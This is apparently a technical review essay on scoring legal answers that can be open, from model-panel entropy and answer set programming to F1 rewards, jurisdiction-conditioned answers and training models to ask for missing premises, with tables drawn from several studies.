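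He and colleagues ran their experiments on 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published to guide its Claude models, not on statutes. They drew their scenarios from WildChat, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations, and set aside 5,000 for testing. For each scenario, a panel of models judged whether the chatbot's response complied with a rule. One panel had five open models: two from the Qwen family, two from Gemma and one from Llama. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the scenarios.

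**Interpretive constraints.** The first remedy was to tell all five models to read the rule in the same way. He and colleagues wrote twelve such instructions. One was narrow and textual, one was broad and based on the rule's purpose, and the other ten came from canons of interpretation that American judges use. They tested these on the five rules with the most disagreement. The average entropies over the 5,000 scenarios were:

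| A response must... | No instruction | Most effective instruction | Least effective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
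| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The most effective instruction varied by rule and reduced disagreement by between a quarter and a third. For two rules, some instructions slightly increased disagreement. For the rule on humanity's benefit, only one of the twelve instructions removed more disagreement than it introduced in scenarios where the models had agreed. Narrowing the set of strategies can raise the entropy, although He et al. argue that it cannot. For example, removing four members of the majority from the 7–3 panel leaves it split three to three and raises the entropy from 0.88 to 1.

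The second remedy, rule refinement, was to rewrite the rule. A single Qwen model played twelve interpreters by following each one's instruction in turn, and a smaller model proposed new wording for five rules. In one version, the smaller model wrote ten candidates per round and the program kept the one with the lowest entropy. In the other, He and colleagues trained the smaller model with GRPO, using a reward weighted 0.8 for agreement among the interpreters and 0.2 for closeness to the original text. The best acceptable revisions lowered average entropy from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. For example, a duty to "minimize overall threats to humanity" became one to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", which lowered its entropy from 0.413 to 0.033.

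Since the interpreters stayed the same, the wording must have caused much of their disagreement, which supports using entropy to measure ambiguity. But a revision can also make a rule clearer by changing its meaning. Seven people checked the revisions for such changes, and a majority accepted the repeated-prompting version for only one rule in five. One of those versions turned a rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include a song or rhyme. Even a revision that was accepted replaced a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture with a ban on promoting or condoning it. A verifier for legal questions cannot revise the rule anyway, because the model must answer under the statute as the legislature wrote it.

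The two panels also gave conflicting results about which rules are ambiguous. The rule on equality had the highest entropy of all 56 on the five-model panel, yet it was among the five most stable when a single model read the rules under twelve different instructions. The five models disagreed about the rules on torture and freedom of thought in only 24 and 21 per cent of scenarios, but these rules were among the four most disputed on the single-model panel. Whether a question is labelled open or settled could therefore depend on the panel's design.

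### Whether models can stand in for independent lawyers

A panel's unanimous answer is good evidence only if its members could easily have disagreed. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, pairs of models agreed with each other 70 to 79 per cent of the time, but each model agreed with the court only about half the time. If two models picked sides independently and chose each party equally often, they would agree on about 50 per cent of questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have favoured one side, or that similar legal training data lead the models to similar answers. The results don't show which explanation is right, but under either one, the models' agreement is not good evidence that the law is settled.

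*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how consulting a model can reduce several plausible readings of a disputed word to one, whereas a judge would normally consider them and justify a choice. If most of the text that ten models learned from treats scooters as vehicles, all ten may answer $150. The entropy is then zero even though the Southern ruling is still the law in the South. Lawyers also learn from the same textbooks, but a lawyer working on a case has a reason to look for the ruling that helps the other side.

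Dong and colleagues tested simulated readers against real ones. They wrote 20 university policies on speech, paired them with 20 cases based on real campus controversies, and had 30 American adults judge each policy. They compared these judgments with those of a language model playing various stakeholders. Their disagreement score for each case is 4m(1 − m), where m is the average judgment on a scale from 0 to 1, so a 7–3 split between judgments of 0 and 1 scores 0.84. The human and simulated rankings of the policies correlated at 0.48, which they call moderate. Asking a model directly to rate a policy's ambiguity did much worse. The participants were not selected for being lawyers, so the test does not show how well a panel would predict legal disagreement.

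One advantage of their score over counting votes is that it separates the uncertainty within each reader from the differences between readers. If ten lawyers are all undecided, the score is 1, the same as when five firmly say yes and five firmly say no. If the ten undecided lawyers had to vote and all happened to choose $150, the entropy of their votes would be 0.

On this evidence, a panel of models is better at finding questions that may be open than at labelling them. A lawyer can then check whether an authority or a sound argument supports each permitted answer. The label "determinate" needs separate evidence, such as a binding ruling or a calculation from undisputed terms, because the panel's agreement could just reflect a shared assumption.

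### Labels that expire

*The U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, listed 106 circuit splits from 2025 in its February edition and 97 in its July edition. Each edition omits decisions that the Supreme Court or the deciding court has since set aside. The conflict may remain after a decision is set aside, because other circuits may still disagree. But a verifier still using the February labels in July could be rewarding some answers for calling settled questions open.

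Labels of "determinate" also go out of date. A question that everyone treats as settled after one circuit's decision becomes disputed when a second circuit disagrees. *Congressional Court Watcher* (2026), also by the Congressional Research Service, records such changes monthly, and its September issue covers splits that emerged or widened in July. *Hallucination-Free?* includes ten questions whose correct answer had changed because of a recent circuit ruling, such as whether a private person in the Eighth Circuit can sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act.

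Legislatures can also settle a question, though they do so less often. One study cited by the Congressional Research Service found 65 cases between 1990 and 1998 in which Congress passed a law to overrule or adopt an appeal court's decision. An amendment and a ruling usually affect past events differently. If the council amends the park ordinance in 2027 to define scooters as vehicles, the old text will normally still govern a scooter left there in 2026. But if a supreme court rules in 2027 that scooters were vehicles under the old text, that ruling will normally apply to a 2026 dispute that is still pending. The label therefore needs both the date of the facts and the date someone last checked the law.

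For question C, a usable label would look something like this:

| What the label records | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facts and their date | One electric scooter, 3 nights in September 2026, region not given |
| Courts covered | Trial courts in all regions |
| Law checked on | 1 October 2026 |
| Text in force | Park ordinance, with no definition of "vehicle" |
| Permitted results | $150 in the North, $0 in the South, either one elsewhere |
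| Authorities | The Northern and Southern appeal rulings |
| Basis for the label | Recorded split, confirmed by a lawyer |
| Events that require a new check | A supreme court ruling, an amendment, or the reversal of either appeal ruling |

The authorities cited in a label matter most when the law changes. If the Southern court reverses itself, a search for the overturned ruling finds every label that depends on it. If the labels contained only the word "open", every open question would have to be checked again to find the affected ones.

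Putting the date into the question solves part of the problem. "On the authorities available on 1 October 2026, what is the charge?" has the same answer even after a later ruling, so the verifier can keep using it. But users will usually ask about current law without giving a date, and a model trained on the dated question would still have to look up whether a court has ruled since.

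## Answers as sets of permissible readings

The label for question C lists two permitted results, $150 and $0. A lawyer can write this list by hand, or a program can compute it if the encoding keeps both readings of "vehicle". Prolog, the language of SARA, is poorly suited to this because a Prolog program normally works from a single interpretation. In answer set programming, a related kind of logic programming, one program can have several solutions, called stable models. Each stable model is a consistent set of conclusions that the program's rules support.

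### A program with two stable models

Question C fits in five lines:

```
nights(3).
vehicle :- not exempt.
exempt :- not vehicle.
charge(50*N) :- vehicle, nights(N), N <= 7.
charge(0) :- exempt.
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and "not" means the program cannot derive the statement after it. The scooter is therefore a vehicle if nothing shows that it is exempt, and exempt if nothing shows that it is a vehicle. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025), a benchmark study of language models, uses the same pair of rules, written with a and b, as an example of a program with two solutions.

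To test a candidate set of conclusions, one deletes every rule with a "not" condition that the candidate contradicts. One then drops the "not" conditions from the remaining rules and works out what follows from those rules. The candidate is a stable model if the resulting set is exactly the same as the candidate.

The candidate with three nights, "vehicle" and a charge of $150 is a stable model. Because it contains "vehicle", the rule for "exempt" is removed. The rule for "vehicle" loses its condition and becomes a fact, the $150 charge follows, and the result matches the candidate. The same steps confirm the set with "exempt" and $0. A set with both labels fails because both rules are removed and neither label follows. A set with neither label fails because both rules become facts and both labels follow. The program therefore has exactly two stable models.

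A conclusion is settled if it holds in every stable model and arguable if it holds in at least one. In logic, cautious reasoning accepts only settled conclusions, while brave reasoning accepts any arguable one. In question C, $150 and $0 are both arguable, but $300 holds in no model, so a verifier can reject it. An open question can have a settled part. If someone leaves a car and a scooter in the park for three nights, the total is $300 or $150, but it is settled that at least $150 is due.

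As with any label, the programmer first needs evidence that scooters have two readings and cars only one.

### School places in Madrid

In *Automated Legal Reasoning with Discretion to Act using s(LAW)*, Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023) applied the technique to the allocation of secondary school places in the Madrid region. They describe s(LAW) as the only system they knew of that could model vague concepts. In the encoding, a student must meet one common requirement, such as belonging to a large family or receiving certain benefits, and one specific requirement, such as having a sibling at the school or living nearby. An exception excludes students who come from non-bilingual schools and want a bilingual class but lack the required English certificate.

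A school counts as nearby if it is in the student's educational district. In cases of force majeure, the authorities may assign students across districts, but the rules do not define these cases in advance. Arias and colleagues encode this ambiguity with the same kind of paired rules as in the scooter program, so force majeure holds in one model and not in another.

They treat discretion similarly but add limits. A school may adopt its own criterion, but only if it serves the procedure's purpose and is lawful. The program then creates one model in which the school applies the criterion and one in which it doesn't. In their example, a criterion favouring foreign students passes both tests. A criterion favouring one ethnic group also promotes diversity, but it fails because it discriminates by race.

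If a fact is unknown, for instance because a family's documents may not be valid, the programmer leaves it out and the program considers both possibilities. Arias and colleagues ran the encoding on six invented students, all of whom came from non-bilingual schools and wanted a bilingual class:

| Student | Situation | Obtains a place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large family, sibling at the school, English certificate | In every model |
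| 2 | As student 1, but no English certificate | In no model |
| 3 | Large family and certificate, but no sibling at the school and in another district | Only if force majeure applies |
| 4 | Sibling at the school, but benefits and certificate unknown | Only if the missing facts are favourable |
| 5 | Foreign student who meets no ordinary requirement | Only if the school applies its own criterion |
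| 6 | Member of the ethnic group that a school wants to favour | In no model |

Places for students 3, 4 and 5 are all arguable, but the law leaves the result open only for students 3 and 5. Student 4's case is open only because papers are missing, and producing them would settle it. A verifier that only counted models would wrongly accept "the law does not settle this" for student 4. The explanations s(LAW) prints name each assumption, so an answer key could record whether each one concerns the law or the facts.

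The force majeure pattern also makes the law look more open than it is. As Arias and colleagues note, the EU's Court of Justice limits the term to abnormal and unforeseeable circumstances outside a party's control, whose consequences the party could not have avoided even with all due care. A storm that makes a school unusable plainly qualifies and an ordinary school year does not, but unless someone adds rules for such clear cases, the program produces both models for each, treating Hart's core and penumbra alike.

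Grimmelmann (2022) argues in *Programming Languages and Law* that the areas of law best suited to this sort of programming use rules instead of standards. The Madrid encoding does include a standard, force majeure, but only as an on-off switch, and the program doesn't represent what the term means.

### Vague terms in the Italian Criminal Code

Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, encode a vague term that has more than two possible values. Under the Italian Criminal Code, snatching an object is snatch theft, but it becomes robbery if the snatching causes violence to the person. The distinction depends on how tightly the object adhered to the victim's body, which Dovier and colleagues say nobody can describe objectively. They encode adherence with a choice rule, which lists several options and sets the minimum and maximum number that may hold. The rule produces one stable model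 per level of adherence.

The limits in a choice rule carry legal content. For the scooter, this line could replace the two "not" rules:

```
1 { vehicle ; exempt } 1.
```

It requires exactly one option and produces the same two models as before. A maximum of 2 would add a third model in which the scooter is both a vehicle and exempt, and the charge is both $150 and $0.

New evidence can remove readings through a denial, a rule that forbids a combination of conclusions. In Dovier and colleagues' example, a photograph shows a gap between the victim's handbag and her waist, and the denial excludes adherence levels below 2. Elsewhere they give level 4 to earrings locked to the earlobes, so higher numbers seem to mean looser adherence in the first example and closer adherence in the second. Reversing the scale like this in an answer key would remove the permitted readings and leave in those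 the evidence excludes.

Dovier and colleagues handle clashes between rulings differently. Their program marks a clash with a "contradiction" label inside a single model. For example, Italy's highest criminal court classed neck pain as an illness in 2008, but a court in Bari held in 2022 that it is only pain, which would rule out the crime of personal injury. The 2008 ruling prevails if the higher court has priority, and the 2022 ruling prevails if the later decision does. The label can alert a judge to the clash, but it is less useful to a verifier than two separate models, each giving the result of following one ruling.

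The two groups also disagree about how to run such programs. s(LAW) starts from a query and explores only the relevant rules, which Arias and colleagues say scales better than computing whole models. Dovier and colleagues reply that systems of this type scale poorly and may return an answer even if the full program has no stable model. For an answer key, the second problem matters more than speed, because an inconsistent encoding should produce an error and not a reward, while the verifier can compute the key once per question and store it.

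Both groups built their systems to reason about cases and explain the results, not to train language models. Arias and colleagues want to show officials the lawful options. Dovier and colleagues recommend their system as support for a judge, who could accept conclusions that hold in every stable model and look further into those that hold in only a few. Using a statute's stable models as an answer key is therefore an untested extension of their work.

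### Scoring a list of answers

The simplest way to use a key with several entries is to accept any one of them. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* requires just one stable model even if the program has several. For question C, a verifier of this kind would give full reward to either $150 or $0, so the language model would gain nothing by mentioning the other reading.

A score that rewards the complete list needs two measures. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are in the key. Recall is the share of the key's entries that the model found. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean, which is low if either measure is low:

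F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × hits ÷ (answers given + answers in the key)

| Model's answer | Score if the key is {150, 0} | Score if the key is {150} |
|---|---|---|
| {150} | 0.67 | 1 |
| {150, 0} | 1 | 0.67 |
| {0} | 0.67 | 0 |
| {150, 0, 300} | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| {300} | 0 | 0 |

This changes what the model learns from the group of eight answers to question C in the first section: four of $150, two of $0, one that gives both, and one of $300. With the key {150, 0}, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.26. The answer that gives both results gets an advantage of +1.44, compared with −1 under the key that followed the North. The answers that give only one permitted result get +0.16, and the $300 answer gets −2.40.

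When should a model list both results if it is unsure whether the question is open? Let q be the probability that the key is {150, 0}, and suppose that otherwise the key is {150}. The expected scores are:

- {150}: (2/3)q + (1 − q) = 1 − q/3
- {150, 0}: q + (2/3)(1 − q) = 2/3 + q/3

Listing both answers scores higher if 2/3 + q/3 > 1 − q/3, which simplifies to q > 1/2. The model should therefore list both when it rates the question as more likely open than not, which seems sensible. But if only a fifth of the training questions are open and the model cannot distinguish them from the rest, its best policy is always to give a single answer.

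The derivation assumes that the model knows which result is correct if the question is determinate. But on question B, it might be 60 per cent sure of $3,450 and 40 per cent sure of $4,050. Answering only $3,450 would then earn 0.60 on average, while listing both figures would guarantee 0.67. F1 rewards hedging on a determinate question whenever the model has two candidates and is less than two-thirds sure of the more likely one, so it does not distinguish a judgment that the law permits both results from uncertainty about which is correct.

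### Training on several answers

In *A²SEARCH*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) used an F1 reward to train models on general knowledge questions instead of legal ones. The models have 3 and 7 billion parameters and answer by searching Wikipedia. Many of the questions are multi-hop, meaning they require a chain of facts. One question is who owns a singer's record label. The singer released music on labels with different owners, but the original dataset contains only one of the possible answers.

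To find alternative answers, Zhang and colleagues had five existing search models each make 16 attempts at each of 49,938 questions. They removed answers equivalent to the reference answer, exact duplicates and, for each question, all answers from models that never found the reference answer. Four language models then judged whether the retrieved evidence supported each of the 208,829 remaining answers. Zhang and colleagues kept the 19,529 that at least three judges accepted and merged those with the same meaning. This gave 19 per cent of the questions at least one alternative answer.

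Requiring at least three votes made a large difference. Two of the researchers checked 100 accepted answers at each threshold and agreed with 64 per cent of those with at least one vote, 79 per cent with at least two, 96 per cent with at least three and 99 per cent with all four. Requiring evidence makes this a stronger test than panel agreement alone.

The filtering step would work badly for law. Suppose the reference answer to question C is $150, and one of the search models has learned the Southern ruling, so it answers $0 all 16 times. The filter would discard all 16 attempts as a sign that the model cannot solve the question. It would keep the Southern reading only if another model answered $0 in some attempts and $150 in others.

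Zhang and colleagues' reward is 0 for a badly formatted response and 0.1 for a well-formatted one with no correct answer. If at least one answer is correct, it is:

reward = 1 − α × (1 − F1)

α sets the penalty for an imperfect list. At 0.2, the model quickly learned to list many answers, while at 0.8 it settled on almost exactly one per question. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.4, which gave a moderate number of answers.

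The arithmetic helps explain this. Suppose a question has one correct answer and the model's best guess has a 30 per cent chance of being right. Giving that guess alone earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 on average. A list of ten guesses that includes the right one has an F1 of 0.18, so it earns 0.84 if α is 0.2, 0.67 if α is 0.4, and 0.35 if α is 0.8. The single guess earns more than the list only at the highest of these settings.

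To measure the effect of the alternative answers, Zhang and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on the same questions with only the original references. The average F1 scores, in per cent, were:

| Test and model size | One reference answer | With alternative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Four multi-hop tests, 3 billion | 35.8 | 43.1 |
| Four multi-hop tests, 7 billion | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| AmbigQA, 3 billion | 38.2 | 43.1 |
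| AmbigQA, 7 billion | 44.6 | 48.1 |

The multi-hop gains are hard to interpret because those tests normally have one reference answer per question, so a model can raise its score by giving two guesses. AmbigQA is better evidence because its human annotators supplied an average of 2.1 answers per question and neither model had trained on it. The gains on AmbigQA suggest that an F1 reward teaches a model to find more of the valid answers, although the larger model still gave only one answer to 77 per cent of the questions.

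Zhang and colleagues also conclude that their models don't give extra answers when a question has only one, but their figures give some reason to doubt this. The larger model gave several answers to 47 per cent of the questions in MuSiQue, a multi-hop test, but they found valid alternatives for only 20 per cent. On the six other tests for which they report both figures, it gave several answers 1.7 to 2.5 times as often as they found alternatives. They call their estimate of valid alternatives coarse, and it may miss some, but the gap is large enough that some of the model's extra answers are probably invalid.

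### Padded lists

A reward that measures only recall does not penalize padding. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) shows this in an experiment that trained a 7-billion-parameter model to call chemistry software. The questions needed 3.15 calls on average, but the model made 18.33 when rewarded for recall alone, and half of those were repeats. Recall reached 98 per cent, but the model used up its allowed calls without answering in 97 per cent of attempts. With each of three versions of an F1 reward, the average number of calls fell to within 0.1 of what the questions needed.

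Some rewards for multiple answers omit this protection on certain questions. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) scores recall if a question has several reference answers and precision if it has one. Adding a second answer to question A would halve the score, but adding $300 to a complete answer to question C would not lower it. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) requires a fixed number of distinct answers and rewards the correct ones. If that number is two, a model has to output a made-up second charge for the car in question A, so it cannot indicate that the law is settled.

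Another option is to adjust the balance between precision and recall. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) and *KnowCoder-A1* (2025) use a generalised F1 with a weight β, where a value below 1 favours precision and a value above 1 favours recall. *KnowCoder-A1* trains first with β at 0.5 and then at 1, so the model learns to give correct answers before it learns to give complete lists. Repeating the derivation for question C shows what β does to the threshold for listing both results:

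| β | List both if the chance that the question is open exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 27% |

A designer who thinks it worse to doubt settled law than to omit a reading could therefore choose a β below 1.

F1 still gives {150, 0, 300} a higher score than {150}, although no reading of the ordinance produces $300. A verifier with a complete set of stable models could give 0 to any list that contains an impossible figure. But on question D, a model that correctly gives $0 for the South and miscalculates the Northern total would then score 0, where F1 would give it 0.5. The stricter rule is easier to justify where the arithmetic is simple.

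### Too many readings

With n open terms and two readings of each, an encoding can have up to 2ⁿ stable models, which is 8 for three terms and 1,024 for ten. Listing all 1,024 would take a very long answer, and each omission would lower its F1 score.

Different combinations of readings often give the same result. Suppose a charge is due only if a vehicle stays overnight, and it is unclear both whether a scooter is a vehicle and whether a stay that ends at 4 a.m. is overnight. Of the four combinations of readings, three give $0 and one gives the full charge. A verifier that compares results therefore has only two entries in its key, but it cannot tell which reading led a model to $0.

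Some combinations are also incoherent. The three scooters in question D are alike in every relevant respect, so a court that calls one a vehicle must call them all vehicles, and only $0 and $3,450 are permissible totals. If a programmer gives each scooter its own choice between "vehicle" and "exempt", the program has eight stable models and eight different totals: $0, $250, $550, $800, $2,650, $2,900, $3,200 and $3,450. Against an answer key listing all eight, the correct answer {3,450, 0} scores 0.40, and $800 scores 0.22 even though no court could lawfully reach it.

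The programmer can fix this by attaching the choice to the term, so that one reading of "electric scooter" applies to all three. Links between different terms need denials, which are rules that exclude models. For example, a denial could rule out any model in which a scooter is a vehicle but a heavier, faster moped is exempt for no separate reason. Horty's ranking of reasons could supply some of these denials. If the programmer misses a link, an incoherent reading stays in the answer key and the verifier will reward it.

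A different answer format would avoid the long lists. A model could state each choice and its effect, such as "$150 if a scooter is a vehicle, otherwise $0". This takes one line per open term if the terms have separate effects. Or the model could write a program, as in Dou and colleagues' benchmark, and the verifier could compare that program's stable models with those of the answer key.

### A tax rule that accepts opposite positions

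US tax law already has a standard, "substantial authority", that more than one answer can meet. A taxpayer who substantially understates income tax owes a penalty of 20 per cent of the resulting underpayment. Outside tax shelters, the penalty does not apply to an item if the taxpayer had substantial authority for how the return treated it. The standard is in Treasury Regulation § 1.6662-4(d) (eCFR, *Substantial understatement of income tax*, as of August 2026).

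The regulation expressly allows "substantial authority for more than one position" on the same item. A position qualifies if the authorities for it are substantial in relation to those against it. This standard is stricter than a reasonable basis but doesn't require a better-than-even chance of being upheld. Two taxpayers could therefore report the same kind of payment in different years and both avoid the penalty, if each treatment had substantial authority. An earlier version of the rule, 26 CFR 1.6661-3, contained the same provision. According to *The Tax Adviser*, a professional magazine, even a position contrary to a regulation could in theory qualify.

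A position can have substantial authority and still be wrong. In one of the regulation's examples, a taxpayer reported $2,734 in tax but owed $12,339. Substantial authority for one item reduces the understatement from $9,605 to $8,163, but the taxpayer still owes the full tax. The standard can therefore identify the positions a person may take without penalty even if only one of them is right, so it avoids the dispute over Dworkin's right-answer thesis.

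A verifier could apply the same idea by grading answers to the question of which positions have substantial authority. The single correct answer is a set, as it is for the question about the range of charges open to the warden. The standard also provides a cut-off that the encodings of Arias and Dovier lack. Those encodings give a stable model to a reading with one weak argument behind it, just as they do to a well-supported reading.

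Someone still has to weigh the authorities, because the regulation gives no numerical threshold for "substantial". Under the regulation, a ruling with materially different facts counts for little, while overruled decisions and the opinions of treatises or tax advisers don't count at all. The taxpayer's own belief is irrelevant. A position can qualify even if its only support is a well-reasoned construction of the statute. By a similar standard, the answer key could include both readings of "vehicle" for a region where no court has ruled.

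## Answers that depend on the jurisdiction

Listing both $150 and $0 is accurate for a region where no court has ruled on scooters, but a trial court in the North may only charge $150. A jurisdiction-conditioned answer keeps this difference. It is a function that takes the governing law and a date and returns the set of results which that law permits on that date. For question C on 1 October 2026, the function is:

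- f(North) = {$150}
- f(South) = {$0}
- f(any other region) = {$150, $0}

If the Southern court reversed itself on 1 December, f(South) would become {$150} from then on. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, propose a similar approach for testing, which checks each legal claim against its authority in a recorded context that includes the jurisdiction, the court and the date. They would label an authority "out of scope" if it came from the wrong place, such as a Californian trial court's order offered as binding in British Columbia. They would label a claim "unsettled" if valid authorities conflicted or none controlled.

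A verifier can score a conditioned answer region by region. Suppose it gives 1 for each correct entry, 0 for an omitted one and −1 for a wrong one, and averages the three. The F1 score from the previous section, which only compares lists of results, gives quite different rewards:

| Answer to question C | F1 against {$150, $0} | Score by region |
|---|---|---|
| $150 in the North, $0 in the South, either one elsewhere | 1 | 1 |
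| $0 in the North, $150 in the South, either one elsewhere | 1 | −0.33 |
| Either one in every region | 1 | −0.33 |
| $150 in every region | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| $150 in the North, with nothing on other regions | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A model that swaps the two regions' rulings gets a perfect F1 score. Anyone who relied on its answer in either region would get the wrong charge.

### What the jurisdiction leaves open

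Naming the jurisdiction removes the disagreement between the North and the South, but not disagreement within one region. A Northern court that has ranked danger above recreation may still decide either way about an ambulance, so the North's entry for an ambulance contains two results. The function therefore has to return a set, even if most sets contain one result.

It may also be unclear which region's law governs. Courts decide this with choice-of-law rules, and each legal system has its own. Suppose a Southern company rents Ana a scooter under a contract that charges $150 for leaving "a vehicle" in a park for three nights. The contract doesn't say whose law applies, and Ana leaves the scooter in a Northern park. A court that applies the law of the place where she parked would probably follow the Northern ruling and decide that she owes $150. A court that applies the law of the company's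 home region would probably decide that she owes nothing. If the choice-of-law rule is unsettled, both results are permissible, even though each region's law on scooters is clear.

An answer key for such a case must first list the laws that the court may apply, then give the results under each. If the court may apply either law, the permitted results are all those listed under either one. A model that answers only "$150 under Northern law, $0 under Southern law" has given the results without saying which laws the court may apply.

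### The same facts under three legal systems

*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests conditioned answers on real law. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract's validity may depend on whether the guardian ratifies it. Under California law, the minor may be able to cancel the contract, and under German law it may need a legal representative's consent, given before or after the purchase.

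The benchmark covers 55 such issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. For each issue, Yang and colleagues wrote seven sets of facts that don't hint at any legal system, which gave 385 sets and 6,149 questions. There are three tasks. In the first, the model answers a multiple-choice question under one named system. In the second, it picks the option that gives the correct combination of conclusions for all three. In the third, it receives a pool of conclusions and has to assign one to each system. The percentages of correct answers for some of the 17 models were:

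| Model | One named system | Combination of three | Assigning each conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 89.2 | 12.1 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise the right conclusions without reliably connecting them to the right legal system. The drop in scores is large enough that this is probably true of some models, but two things suggest that the scores exaggerate the problem.

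The second task seems easy to solve by elimination. Qwen3-8B was right on 94.8 per cent of the single-system questions for China, 89.6 per cent for California and 57.1 per cent for Germany. If it worked out each system separately with that accuracy, it would get all three right about 49 per cent of the time (0.948 × 0.896 × 0.571). It scored 89.2 per cent on the second task, so the wrong options must have helped it.

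GPT-5.6's errors on the third task are also strange. It assigned all three conclusions correctly in 43.7 per cent of cases, and its accuracy for each system was only slightly higher, at 47 to 51 per cent. If those figures cover the same questions, it got only about 8 per cent of the individual assignments right in the cases where it made any mistake. A model that confused California with Germany would still get China right, so failing on all three at once looks more like trouble with the answer format. Llama's accuracy of 77.8 per cent for California, against 46.6 for GPT-5.6, also suggests a format problem.

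The third task is still the best of the three to model a verifier on, because it catches swapped conclusions. But it has no equivalent of the entry for "any other region". Yang and colleagues removed questions with more than one defensible answer and required three language models to agree on every question before lawyers reviewed it. Each legal system therefore has exactly one right conclusion, and the facts never raise a choice-of-law problem.

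They also fine-tuned small models on the benchmark's training questions, using supervised learning from correct answers rather than a verifier's rewards. This greatly improved the models' citations and kept their answers accurate. Giving the models retrieved legal texts without fine-tuning helped much less.

### The jurisdiction a chatbot assumes

CrossLex names the legal systems that answers should cover, but people who ask chatbots about their rights often don't name one. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts on topics such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. They wrote each prompt in English and Chinese and ran it under three conditions: with no system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), with one asking for a helpful and concise answer, and with one requiring a single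 answer. An annotator read all 2,520 responses and recorded which country's rules each one used.

The language of the prompt strongly affected which country's rules the models used. When told to give a single answer, they used US rules in 74.5 per cent of responses to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3 per cent of responses to Chinese prompts. The effect was in the same direction for all seven models and in all three conditions. A Chinese speaker who lives in Germany could easily get a fluent answer based on the wrong country's rules.

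The demand for a single answer mattered as well, although mostly in English. The percentages of responses that used one country's rules (the US, China or any other) were:

| Developer and language | No system prompt | Single answer demanded |
|---|---|---|
| American models, English | 30.4 | 91.6 |
| American models, Chinese | 43.7 | 59.6 |
| Chinese models, English | 25.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese models, Chinese | 63.4 | 52.8 |

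Without the demand, most of the English responses compared several countries or stayed general. A single answer key applies similar pressure throughout training, although the audit only changed prompts and didn't train any models. The audit's prompts are also bare phrases, while a real user might mention a city or an agency that identifies the country.

Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the location, or say at the start which country its answer covers.

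### Training a model to ask for what is missing

A question that leaves out the jurisdiction is missing a premise it needs for a unique answer. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on incomplete questions of this kind in mathematics and logic. They took problems with known answers, had a model map how each answer follows from the stated conditions, and then removed or altered a condition the answer relied on. In one problem, a student in a ten-question contest gains 5 points for each correct answer, loses 2 for each wrong one and scores 29, which means that 7 answers were correct. The incomplete version leaves out the 5 and the 2, so the number of correct answers can't be determined.

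This produced 120,000 incomplete problems. A language model checked that each was unanswerable, and its judgments matched those of human experts on 93 per cent of a sample of 556.

During training, a second model sorts each response to an incomplete problem into one of five categories, and the category determines the reward. Applied to question C, they would look like this:

| Response | Category | Reward |
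|---|---|---|
| In which region is the park? | Asks for the missing premise | 1.0 |
| $150 in the North, $0 in the South, either one elsewhere | Gives a conditional answer | 0.6 |
| I can't give a charge without knowing the region | Abstains | 0.3 |
| Assuming the park is in the North, $150 | States an assumption | −0.3 |
| $150 | Assumes silently | −1.0 |

The main experiment used PPO to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. PPO is an older relative of GRPO that compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average. About 30 per cent of the training problems were incomplete, and on the others the model earned a reward for a correct final answer. Tong and colleagues compared the result with plain training on complete problems only, and with training that rewarded "I don't know" on the incomplete ones.

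To score responses on a separate set of 274 incomplete problems, they replaced the five rewards with 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0 points. The other columns show the percentage of ordinary problems solved on three mathematics tests, the last of which is the hardest:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Incomplete problems | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 22.81 | 83.69 | 75.20 | 37.08 |
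| Plain | 8.66 | 93.85 | 93.40 | 64.58 |
| "I don't know" | 48.72 | 88.02 | 92.40 | 63.33 |
| Ask, condition or abstain | 51.73 | 91.50 | 92.60 | 64.16 |

Plain training made the model much worse at handling incomplete problems than it was before reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the concern that a model trained with single answer keys, which sees only answerable questions, learns to answer everything. Prompting a plainly trained model to express its uncertainty does not solve the problem, since that approach scored only 9.58.

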